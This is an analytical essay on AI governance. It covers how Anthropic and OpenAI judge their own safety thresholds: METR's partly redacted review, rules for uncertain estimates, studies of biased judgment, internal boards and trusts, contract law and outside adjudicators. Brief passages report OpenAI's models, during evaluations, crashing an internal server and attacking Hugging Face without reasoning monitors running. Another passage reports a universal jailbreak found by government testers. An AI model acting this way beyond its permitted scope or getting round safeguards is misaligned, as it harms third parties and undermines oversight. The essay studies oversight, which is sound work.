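| What METR saw | The internal risk report | Internal data on many parts of research, and about 15 interviews |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any of it | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic did | Removed nothing | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more formal power over the October review, but it withheld more information from readers in November. An evaluator with better access learns more confidential information, so the developer has more to remove.

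Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions on the day METR published. He wrote that the evidence was commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the gaps made METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping other companies go faster is serious, since the main danger METR was assessing is that AI progress runs ahead of people's ability to control it. But that concern applies best to details of how Anthropic speeds up its research, and it is less clear why a forecast of a model's score would help a competitor much.

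Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence had made METR take the doubling more seriously. The redactions therefore made the case for a crossing look weaker to the public than it did to METR. They are poor evidence that Anthropic meant to hide a crossing, since it declared the threshold met five days later. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal. thezvi suggested that Congress ask to see the full report and, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, that it use a subpoena.

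### One estimate, three rules

Even if Anthropic and METR had agreed on every number, they would still have needed a rule for comparing an uncertain estimate with 2. The simplest rule uses the central estimate, a strict one requires the whole confidence interval to lie above 2, and a cautious one requires only that the interval extend above 2.

| Rule for declaring the threshold met | METR's figure | Met? | Central estimate at which the rule would trigger |
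|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate above 2 | 1.9 | No | 2.0 |
| Lower bound above 2 | 1.5 | No | About 2.5 |
| Upper bound above 2 | 2.8 | Yes | About 1.4 |

The last column assumes that the interval keeps the same proportions. The lower bound is 79 percent of the central estimate (1.5 ÷ 1.9), so the central estimate has to reach about 2.5 (2 ÷ 0.79) before the lower bound passes 2. With identical data, a company could therefore declare the threshold met when its research looked 1.4 times as fast as before, or wait until it looked 2.5 times as fast.

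METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 gives the same results under the second and third rules. It gives no result under the first, because "about twice" is neither above nor below 2. The 1.97 figure doesn't settle the question either. It is only 0.03 below the threshold, while the interval around METR's main estimate is 1.3 wide, so a different choice of benchmarks could easily have moved the figure above 2.

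The rules also create different incentives for collecting data. Under the lower-bound rule, poor data helps a developer that doesn't want to act, because noisier measurements widen the interval and push its lower end down. Under the upper-bound rule, the same developer would want better data, because a narrower interval could fall entirely below 2. The upper-bound rule is the better choice for an early warning. If the interval is read loosely as a range of likely values, the chance that the true factor exceeded 2 was about 40 percent, far too high to rule out.

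### The words that matter more than the number

An analyst has to make several choices before there is a number to compare with the threshold's seemingly precise factor of 2. Lorica notes that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, almost every version still came out at around 2. The 1.4 estimate might mean that Anthropic had merely been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models to the tests less than they had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the check convinced him.

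**Which baseline.** METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The policy asks for comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic had made without AI's help. If one stretch had been 20 percent faster than METR's baseline, the factor would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6:

1.9 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.6

The other half of the baseline could push the factor up instead. Anthropic's researchers were already using Claude to write code in 2025. If that help had made them 10 percent faster during METR's baseline period, their pace without AI would have been lower, and the factor would rise to about 2.1:

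1.9 × 1.1 ≈ 2.1

Both adjustments are invented, but neither is far-fetched, and the first would keep Anthropic below the threshold while the second would take it across.

The policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the estimate that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase easily meets that test. Requiring that AI alone had doubled the pace would have set a much harder one. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. The total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI's share of the increase amounted to a doubling. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent estimate, so readers cannot tell whether a sceptic would have put the figure at 50 percent.

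The phrase "in one year" in the threshold suggests a full year of faster progress. The change seems to have begun around October 2025, so by 15 July 2026 it had lasted about nine months. Someone reluctant to declare the threshold met could have asked to wait for the rest of the year. The words "observe or expect" are a good answer to that, but they make the judgment depend on a forecast, as does the requirement that the trend be likely to accelerate further. METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that seemed likely to hold progress back over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in the latest one.

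The index measures tasks with clear answers, and METR limited its conclusion to those. Progress in planning a research programme or noticing that a result is wrong may have sped up less. Rodriguez notes that the evidence is mixed, since AI's scores in mathematics have not risen much faster even as models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

People at METR also interpret these words differently. Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, read the report alongside the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her judgment was about October, while the August report covered July, so she and the METR researchers who doubted that Anthropic had crossed it by July could both be right.

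### Anthropic changes its answer

McCandlish replied on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, although it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of the pace of its research, its position under the policy and new steps on safety and security.

Part of the answer came sooner, in documents for investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to the US securities regulator. Zinner compared three versions of the filing.

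| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors about the threshold |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had in the past failed to identify one until afterwards, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

Anthropic based the last finding on its expectations for future models and the general speed of its progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. It also dropped a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner's newsletter credits a bot as co-author, but Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian article relaying Gizmodo, reports the same change between the filings of 2 and 10 November.

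A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. They show that a clause should specify whether its trigger applies to a model or to the developer, because otherwise a company can truthfully report that no model has met the threshold even when its research has.

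Acting on a forecast makes sense here. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, which show an acceleration only after the research is finished. If it had waited for the lower end of a confidence interval to pass 2, its plans for recording AI development and tightening security would have come even later. But while METR could examine the evidence about July, nobody outside the company can check a finding based on future models, because Anthropic doesn't say which models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

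It is also easier for a company to admit that it has crossed a threshold when the consequences are small. Anthropic's finding did not force a pause, and GovAI had argued that removing the pledge to pause unilaterally would make the company more candid about thresholds like this one. The episode fits that argument, although METR's report and the legal risk of misleading investors probably also influenced the admission.

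Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, and the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was the August risk report. It is unclear whether the fuller account McCandlish promised had appeared by the end of the month.

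Amodei's essay of 30 November contained new steps, but they are hard to count as results of the finding that the threshold had been met. According to Tech Trenches, the delay to the training run was the one Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October, two weeks before it declared the threshold met. The 14-day wait addresses the same danger as the threshold, but it applies whether or not AI has doubled the pace of research.

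## Letting the developer judge: staff, committees, boards and trusts

Anthropic judged its own research threshold twice in 2026 and reached different answers. Its staff had a stake in the result, and the evidence was mixed. Economists and psychologists have put volunteers in a similar position to study how a stake affects the judgment of people trying to be honest.

### What a stake does to an honest judgment

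In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a car driver for 100,000 dollars. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Before trying to settle, each student privately guessed what a Texas judge had awarded after reading the same file. Students earned a small bonus if their guess was within 5,000 dollars of the judge's award.

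The motorcyclists' guesses averaged about 18,600 dollars higher than the drivers' among students who knew their roles before they read the file, and about 6,900 dollars higher among students who learned their roles only after reading. Failing to settle cost both sides money, but 28 percent of the pairs in the first group failed to settle, compared with 6 percent in the second.

The students had no reason to lie, since their guesses were private and the bonus rewarded accuracy. The two sides seem to have weighed the evidence differently as they read it, which they could do because the file left room for argument. If it had included the judge's award, both sides would have guessed the same number. A loosely defined trigger leaves similar room for argument, and a developer's staff always know which side they are on before they read the evidence.

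In a later experiment, warning students about this bias made no difference. Asking each student to list the weaknesses in their own case shrank the gap between the guesses from about 21,800 dollars to 4,700 and cut failures to settle from 35 to 4 percent. A company could easily copy this by requiring anyone who wants to find that a trigger has not been met to first write the best case that it has been.

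People can also avoid learning what would oblige them to act. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), each participant chose between two ways of paying themselves and a stranger. One option gave the participant 6 dollars and the stranger 1, and the other gave each of them 5. In another version, participants could see only their own payment, and the 6-dollar option was equally likely to give the stranger 1 dollar or 5. They could find out which by clicking a button for free, but 14 of 32 didn't. When the 6-dollar option did give the stranger 1 dollar, 63 percent chose it, compared with 26 percent in the first version.

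A 2023 review by Vu and colleagues of 22 such studies, with more than 6,500 participants, found that about 40 percent chose not to know. This failing seems different from the one in the lawsuit experiment, because these participants could have learned the facts with certainty. A precise trigger doesn't help if the developer can decide not to run the test. Dana, Weber and Kuang also tried a version with two deciders, in which the stranger lost out only if both chose the selfish option. About two thirds of the deciders chose the selfish option, which is some evidence against expecting a committee to be more careful than one person.

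In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) had participants value a fictitious company that was for sale. Some acted as auditors for the seller, who wanted a high valuation, and others for the buyer, who wanted a low one. Each auditor gave a public valuation and then a private one, and the researchers paid them for how close the private one came to impartial experts' estimate. According to a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, the private valuations of the sellers' auditors averaged about 30 percent higher than those of the buyers' auditors. Acting for one side was enough to bias the auditors, even though they had no shares in the company.

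Most of these participants were students playing for small sums, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to what happens inside a company. Professionals may do better, but in a study described in the 2002 article, 139 working auditors who judged five ambiguous cases were about 30 percent more likely to approve a company's accounts if they imagined that the company had hired them. Company staff could also do better than laboratory participants because they can check each other's work and will have to live with a mistake. Some may lean towards finding danger. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), said that many of Anthropic's employees had joined because safety was its "guiding light". The experiments still show that people can be biased even when they are sincere and paid for accuracy.

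### Five inside adjudicators

OpenAI and Anthropic have each spread the job of judging across several people and bodies. The table lists five of them, starting with those closest to management.

| Adjudicator | Who appoints and removes it | Financial position | What it sees | Can it start an inquiry? | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | The company | Employee; both publicly named holders are co-founders | The company's internal evidence | Yes | Only through company reports |
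| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Company leadership | Employees | Test results and safeguard plans | It can ask for more evidence | Only through company reports |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | The nonprofit's board | Part-time directors | What the company provides; the nonprofit has a right to information | Yes | No regular reports of its own |
| Board of directors (Anthropic) | The trust elects four members; the founders control the other three | Includes two co-founders | Management's reports | Yes | Only through company reports |
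| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Existing trustees; founders and shareholders can dissolve it | No financial stake | Briefings, and notice of some decisions | It can request an outside review | No regular reports of its own |

None of the five routinely reports to the public in its own name, so outsiders mostly learn about a decision from the company whose conduct was being judged.

### The officer and the advisory group

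In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, as GovAI notes. In 2025 the officer approved training and deployment decisions together with the chief executive and settled questions about what the policy meant. So the same person could both interpret a vague phrase and apply it. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, staff could report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and a report about the officer's own conduct could go to the board.

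The officer sees the evidence early and is the only adjudicator in the table who can act within hours. But the job offers little protection from colleagues or from the company's finances. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held it until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over. NPR puts each co-founder's stake at more than 20 billion dollars after the company's stock-market listing. If news of a delay cut the share price by 5 percent, a co-founder serving as the officer would lose about a billion dollars on paper. Such a loss may have limited influence, since the founders have pledged to give most of their wealth away and would still be extremely rich. An officer's attachment to a company he helped to build may influence him more, and the auditing experiment suggests that far weaker attachments can bias people.

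OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, has a narrower role than Anthropic's officer because it only makes recommendations to the company's leadership. If the leadership overrules it, the public may never find out.

Its reviews are also done under launch deadlines. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week, and that staff were invited to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

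By September 2026 the group was also working from an incomplete framework. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for Critical models to the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it rated Astra Critical. The coalition concluded that OpenAI was improvising its protections when it already needed them. An adviser with no earlier standard to compare safeguards with will find it hard to tell the leadership that they are insufficient.

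In May 2026 OpenAI also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it doesn't follow this framework, but according to Not For Private Gain, the framework leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI could therefore drop its internal adjudicator without violating the commitments that California enforces.

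### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Under the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models". Not For Private Gain explains that it can do so even if a model is below every threshold in the company's framework. The committee therefore doesn't have to find that a trigger has been met, and the company can't use vague wording to escape its decision.

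The committee's chair cannot sit on the board of the for-profit company. The nonprofit is entitled to the information it needs about the company's research, models and staff. Directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", which the attorneys general defined to include all of the committee's decisions. It is unclear whether the committee could use this to take up the assist clause, because OpenAI has not published the documents that describe the committee's powers in detail.

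The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its questions had held up other releases. He said the company had not pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain. This is the best available evidence that an adjudicator inside the company can hold up a release. But he didn't say which models the committee had delayed or for how long, and outsiders learned about the delays only because a co-founder had sued the company.

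The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much the committee depends on what staff notice and pass on. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to an evaluation, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The attack came the following weekend, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents.

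A power to halt releases would have done little here, because the models did the damage during testing. The committee could have required other safeguards, but only if it had understood what was happening. OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on those evaluations. There is no evidence that anyone left them off to avoid bad news, but an adjudicator that relies on the company for information also misses what the company fails to detect.

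The committee's members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026 there was no public sign that they had their own staff. They may also have reasons to favour speed. The Foundation's 26 percent stake was worth 130 billion dollars when the restructuring closed, implying a total value of about 500 billion for the company. The Foundation also holds a warrant for more shares that pays off if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which would value the company at about 5 trillion at the original number of shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. The members would not receive the money themselves, but the auditors in the experiment did not own any part of their clients either.

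### The boards, and what happened in November 2023

A full board can do what no officer or committee can, which is replace the chief executive. At OpenAI the nonprofit appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but so can the company's shareholders, by a two-thirds vote and no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. With the Foundation's October 2025 stake of 26 percent voting against, about nine in ten of the other shares would have to vote for removal:

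66.7 ÷ 74 ≈ 0.90

That is a high bar, but the overlap between the two boards is probably a bigger problem, because it means most of the directors supervise themselves. According to Not For Private Gain, David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors OpenAI had added to both boards by September, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

Anthropic's trust had a board majority only when all four of its seats were filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the seven-seat board as it stood on 7 October, shortly before the company went public. One of the trust's seats had been empty since May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the company's president; and an investors' representative. If the trust's three appointees had voted against these three, the chief executive would have broken the tie.

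A clear majority was not enough for OpenAI's earlier board. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this because the nonprofit controlled the business and investors had no vote. But the directors gave no details, so staff had no evidence beyond the directors' statement.

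Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many employees expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about 86 billion dollars. Within five days Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

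A law firm's review, whose conclusions OpenAI published in March 2024, found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their decision had not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board was therefore not judging a safety trigger, but the crisis shows that a board can have the formal power to make a decision without the power to make it last. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they needed employees to keep working for his successor, and Microsoft had offered those employees jobs.

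How much support an adjudicator needs depends on the promised action. A committee that delays a release for a month needs the company only to hold off on launching. Staff keep their jobs and shares, and the decision is easy to reverse. Kolter's account of delays without pushback fits this. A board carrying out the assist clause would have to tell thousands of people to stop competing and help a rival, while suppliers, investors and customers looked for ways to leave. That would be at least as hard as removing Altman. A board that expects to face such a decision should find out beforehand whose cooperation it would need, and explain its reasons publicly on the day it decides.

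### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its trust to be more independent of management. The trustees hold Class T shares, which have no economic value but let them elect and remove directors. In 2023 the trust could elect only a few directors, and the number was due to grow over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to prevent the trustees from having any financial interest in the company.

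The trust was slow to use its power. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a critical LessWrong post, said that the trust had appointed only one director when it was entitled to appoint three of five. It had also shrunk to three trustees, none with technical expertise in AI. By October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

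*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must tell the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which Nasdaq would normally require to be independent. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". So having an independent trust lets management keep a seat on the committee that hears about new trustees in advance.

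Trustees can also leave to join the company they oversee. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, joined the trust in January 2026 and stepped down in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei (Business Standard, *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*). Nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected his decisions as a trustee. But an adjudicator who may want a job with the promisor is not fully independent, even if they own no shares in it. A drafter could bar adjudicators from working for the developer for, say, two years after they leave.

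The trust's access to information has improved since April 2026, when Anthropic became required to brief it regularly. The trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. According to loops, Anthropic's charter also requires it to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Few bodies inside an AI company can start an inquiry that management hasn't asked for, so the right to request an outside review may be the trust's most useful power. But the trust usually has no say in whether a threshold has been met. Its approval is needed only in special cases, such as when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to continue.

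If the trustees disagreed with the company's finding, they would have to act through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They could replace the directors they appointed, and the new majority could then overrule or remove him. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. This would probably take weeks, so it is a poor fit for a 14-day wait.

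Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 left the trust's majority in place but gave the founders more power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the seven co-founders a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders can therefore put little direct pressure on the board. They can still sell their shares, and a falling price would affect everyone at the company who owns stock.

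The founders can also end the trust if all seven agree and a majority of the shareholders who can vote on it approve, according to NPR. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to delay a model. thezvi reads the filing the same way. He adds that employees receive their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes may care less about their own gains. One founder could save the trust by refusing to end it, but the trustees might prefer to give way on a particular model rather than find out whether any founder would refuse.

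Before these terms were public, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that the trust might be weak in practice even if nobody intended that, and pointed to OpenAI as an example. The trust agreement was still unpublished on 7 October 2026, according to loops. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, credits agreement between the trust and the founders with helping Anthropic hold back Mythos for several months, but told NPR that they felt they were leading at the time. Nobody has yet seen the trust oppose the founders over a decision that would lose the company its lead, which is when its opposition would be most useful.

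### How contract law treats a party that judges its own condition

Companies often sign contracts that let one side decide whether a condition has been met, and courts have set limits on how that side may decide. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a California property developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could find tenants on leases "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out, arguing that the buyer had promised nothing because he could always say he was unsatisfied. The California Supreme Court held that the contract was binding because the buyer had to judge the leases in good faith.

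When a contract depends on one party's satisfaction, American courts generally apply one of two tests. If the condition concerns taste or personal judgment, that party only has to be honest. If it concerns something an outsider could assess, such as whether a machine works, courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), General Motors' representative rejected a factory's aluminium walls because their finish didn't look uniform in bright sunlight. The contract gave the owner the final say, even on artistic effect, but the court applied the reasonable-person test because plain factory walls are rarely built for their beauty, and the builder won.

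The difference matters because the students who guessed the judge's award would have passed a test of honesty, even though those on one side guessed thousands of dollars more than those on the other. A reasonableness test would catch at least some of this bias, because someone else repeats the judgment. A drafter can ask for that test by writing "if a reasonable expert with the same evidence would conclude" instead of "if we conclude". It is unclear whether a company's view of catastrophic risk is more like a view of a factory wall or a matter of personal judgment, and a court that could not assess the science might test only for honesty.

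Courts also stop a party from benefiting by blocking a condition. In *Mackay v Dick*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1881, a contractor had agreed to buy a digging machine if it could excavate a set amount in a day at a particular site. He then failed to prepare the site for a proper trial, so the machine never passed the test. The Lords made him pay for it anyway because he had prevented it from passing. A developer that skips a capability test, or runs it half-heartedly, closely resembles that contractor. If the same rule applied to the developer's promise, a court could treat the trigger as met.

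The rule seldom applies, because most AI safety promises aren't contracts. A contract normally requires another party to have given something in return. Someone who acted on a promise can sometimes enforce it without a contract, but they must show that the promise was definite enough to rely on and that they lost something by relying on it. A member of the public who hoped that OpenAI would stop competing would struggle to show either.

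Courts also read companies' public standards narrowly. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), employees of Wal-Mart's foreign suppliers sued over its code of conduct, which set labour standards for suppliers and let Wal-Mart inspect their factories. A federal appeals court held that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised to do so, and that the workers could not enforce the code. Many statements in AI companies' frameworks similarly describe what the company may do or expects to do. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general are unusual because someone has clear authority to enforce them. SB 53 and securities law cover some other promises, but they mainly require companies to follow their published frameworks and not mislead people. If the framework lets the company decide whether a trigger has been met, an honest finding that it has not will usually satisfy both.

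### What a developer judges better than an outsider

The developer's own staff usually know the most about its models. They have seen earlier models fail, they know which test results came from a broken script, and they hear about problems before anyone writes them down. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to form a view on a question that the company's researchers had faced for months. Gadinis told NPR that the companies know their models better than anyone, "to the extent that someone understands them".

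Internal judges can also act sooner. Even a day is too long to wait if a model might be breaking out of its test environment. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra the day after forming them, and new restrictions were already under way. An outside panel would first have needed to agree on a meeting time, sign confidentiality terms and read the results.

Keeping the judgment inside the company also keeps the evidence secret. Anthropic had a serious reason for redacting METR's report, because the details could help rivals go faster. But a developer can give the same reason for withholding evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell whether the reason is real.

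There is also a case for leaving responsibility with the people who build the models. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on its builders' choices. An engineer who must personally sign a finding may look harder for problems than one who expects an outsider to catch them. If an outside body clears a model that later causes harm, the developer can point to the clearance in its defense. The experiment with two deciders suggests what can happen when each person thinks the outcome depends partly on someone else.

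Outsiders have biases too, particularly if the developer pays them, and self-assessment has sometimes gone against the company's interest, as when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability. Critics sometimes reply that announcing a danger also advertises a model's capability, but both companies took on real burdens, and courts have long given extra weight to admissions against interest.

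The same reasoning suggests when a developer's own finding should be enough. Its finding that a trigger has been met is fairly credible if it goes against the developer's interests, and should take effect at once without anyone's approval. A second judge should check its finding that a trigger has not been met. This arrangement uses the developer's knowledge and speed where a quick decision protects people, and adds a check only where the company would gain from deciding alone. The 2019 Microsoft contract would have needed the reverse, because OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI. The drafter therefore has to ask which finding the promisor would prefer.

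## Giving the judgment to an outside body

A testing organisation, an auditor, a panel of experts, a government agency or a court could check a developer's finding that its trigger has not been met. Most of the outsiders who examine AI developers today only report what they find, and the developer decides what to do.

### Reporting and deciding

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own testers could no longer get past the safeguards. OpenAI released the model even though AISI could not properly test the final version.

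The fix may well have worked. But AISI could only report its findings, so the missing test did not delay the release. If OpenAI had promised to release the model only after AISI confirmed the safeguards, it would have had to wait for that test.

An outsider's finding binds a developer only if a law or an agreement makes it binding. EU law lets the European Commission classify models. Private parties can get a similar result through expert determination, in which a contract makes an expert's decision binding. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services*, an English case from 1989, the price of a company depended on its sales, and the contract let independent accountants determine the sales figure if the parties disagreed. The sellers thought the accountants had left out some sales. The Court of Appeal refused to reopen the figure because the accountants had done the job the contract gave them.

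A promise to the public has no other party to sign such a contract, but the developer can find one. It could write the adjudicator's role into an agreement with a state attorney general, as OpenAI did with other duties in 2025, or into a contract with an insurer or a rival that has made the same promise. A weaker version would let the developer's board overrule the adjudicator, but the adjudicator's finding would take effect after, say, seven days unless the directors voted to reject it and published their reasons.

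In all these versions, the outsider decides only whether the condition has been met. The clause already states what the developer must do next, so the outsider doesn't have to run the company.

### Seven candidates

| Candidate | What it can see | How fast it can answer | What its finding does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator, such as METR | What the developer agrees to show | Weeks | Informs the public |
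| Government testing institute, such as AISI | What the developer agrees to show | Days or weeks | Informs the government and sometimes the public |
| Licensed auditor | The records that the audit rules cover | Months, on a regular cycle | Gives or withholds a certificate |
| Expert panel | What the contract entitles it to | Weeks, if its members are already in place | Binds the parties, if the contract says so |
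| Government agency | What the law lets it demand | Weeks to years | Binds the developer, subject to appeal |
| Attorney general | Documents, by subpoena | Months or years | Starts a lawsuit or a settlement |
| Court | Evidence that each side brings or must hand over | Years | Binds the parties |

Evaluators know best how to draw out a model's capabilities, but their results seldom settle on their own whether a trigger has been met. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about settings other than the one tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. Someone therefore has to weigh the results alongside other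 evidence, which takes a different skill from running the tests.

A developer may also show less to an evaluator that has the power to rule. METR depends on companies for access, and a company has more to fear from an evaluator that can stop a training run than from one that writes a report. A drafter can have an evaluator collect the evidence and a separate panel rule on it. The clause would then have to guarantee the evaluator's access, with the ruling going against the developer by default if the developer refuses.

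Auditors are good at checking whether a company did what its rules require, such as running a test on time with the agreed tools. They need a standard to check against, so they're poorly suited to judging whether a system is "value-aligned". A panel can handle a vague phrase better and is easy to set up by contract, but outsiders may learn little about who sits on it, as with the panel Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025.

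An attorney general can demand documents and doesn't need the developer's goodwill, but has to choose which cases to bring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI in 2025, then brought his own in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company. He still has to persuade a court. For a conditional commitment, an attorney general is probably more useful enforcing someone else's finding. If a panel had already ruled that a trigger was met, and the developer had agreed with the state to obey the panel, Bonta would only have to show that the developer had disobeyed.

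### What Musk v. OpenAI decided about founding promises

A court can rule without any agreement in advance, and Musk's lawsuit tested how well that works for a loosely worded promise. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He claimed that the gifts came with two terms, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would keep its technology open source. Neither term is the assist clause, which OpenAI published after Musk had made most of his gifts. But Musk needed a court to enforce statements that nobody had put into a contract, as anybody relying on the Charter would.

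Musk first asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. She refused in March 2025 because whether his gifts had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. A charitable trust obliges whoever holds the money to use it for a stated public purpose. Someone seeking an order before trial normally has to show that they will probably win, so an even chance is usually not enough. OpenAI finished restructuring that October, seven months before the verdict.

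In January 2026 the judge sent the main claims to trial. Her reasoning, in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, may help people who rely on loosely worded promises. A gift for an organisation's general purposes doesn't create a trust, but a broad purpose can be specific enough to create one. Her example was a gift to a hospital "to support medical research", which creates a trust even though the hospital does such research anyway. Whether Musk had attached his two terms was a disputed question of fact for trial.

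The order also lists who may sue: the attorney general or another suitable public officer, the trustees, the donor, and anyone else with a special interest in the trust. Members of the general public are not on the list, so a rival that OpenAI had failed to assist would have to argue that it had a special interest, and that argument looks hard to win.

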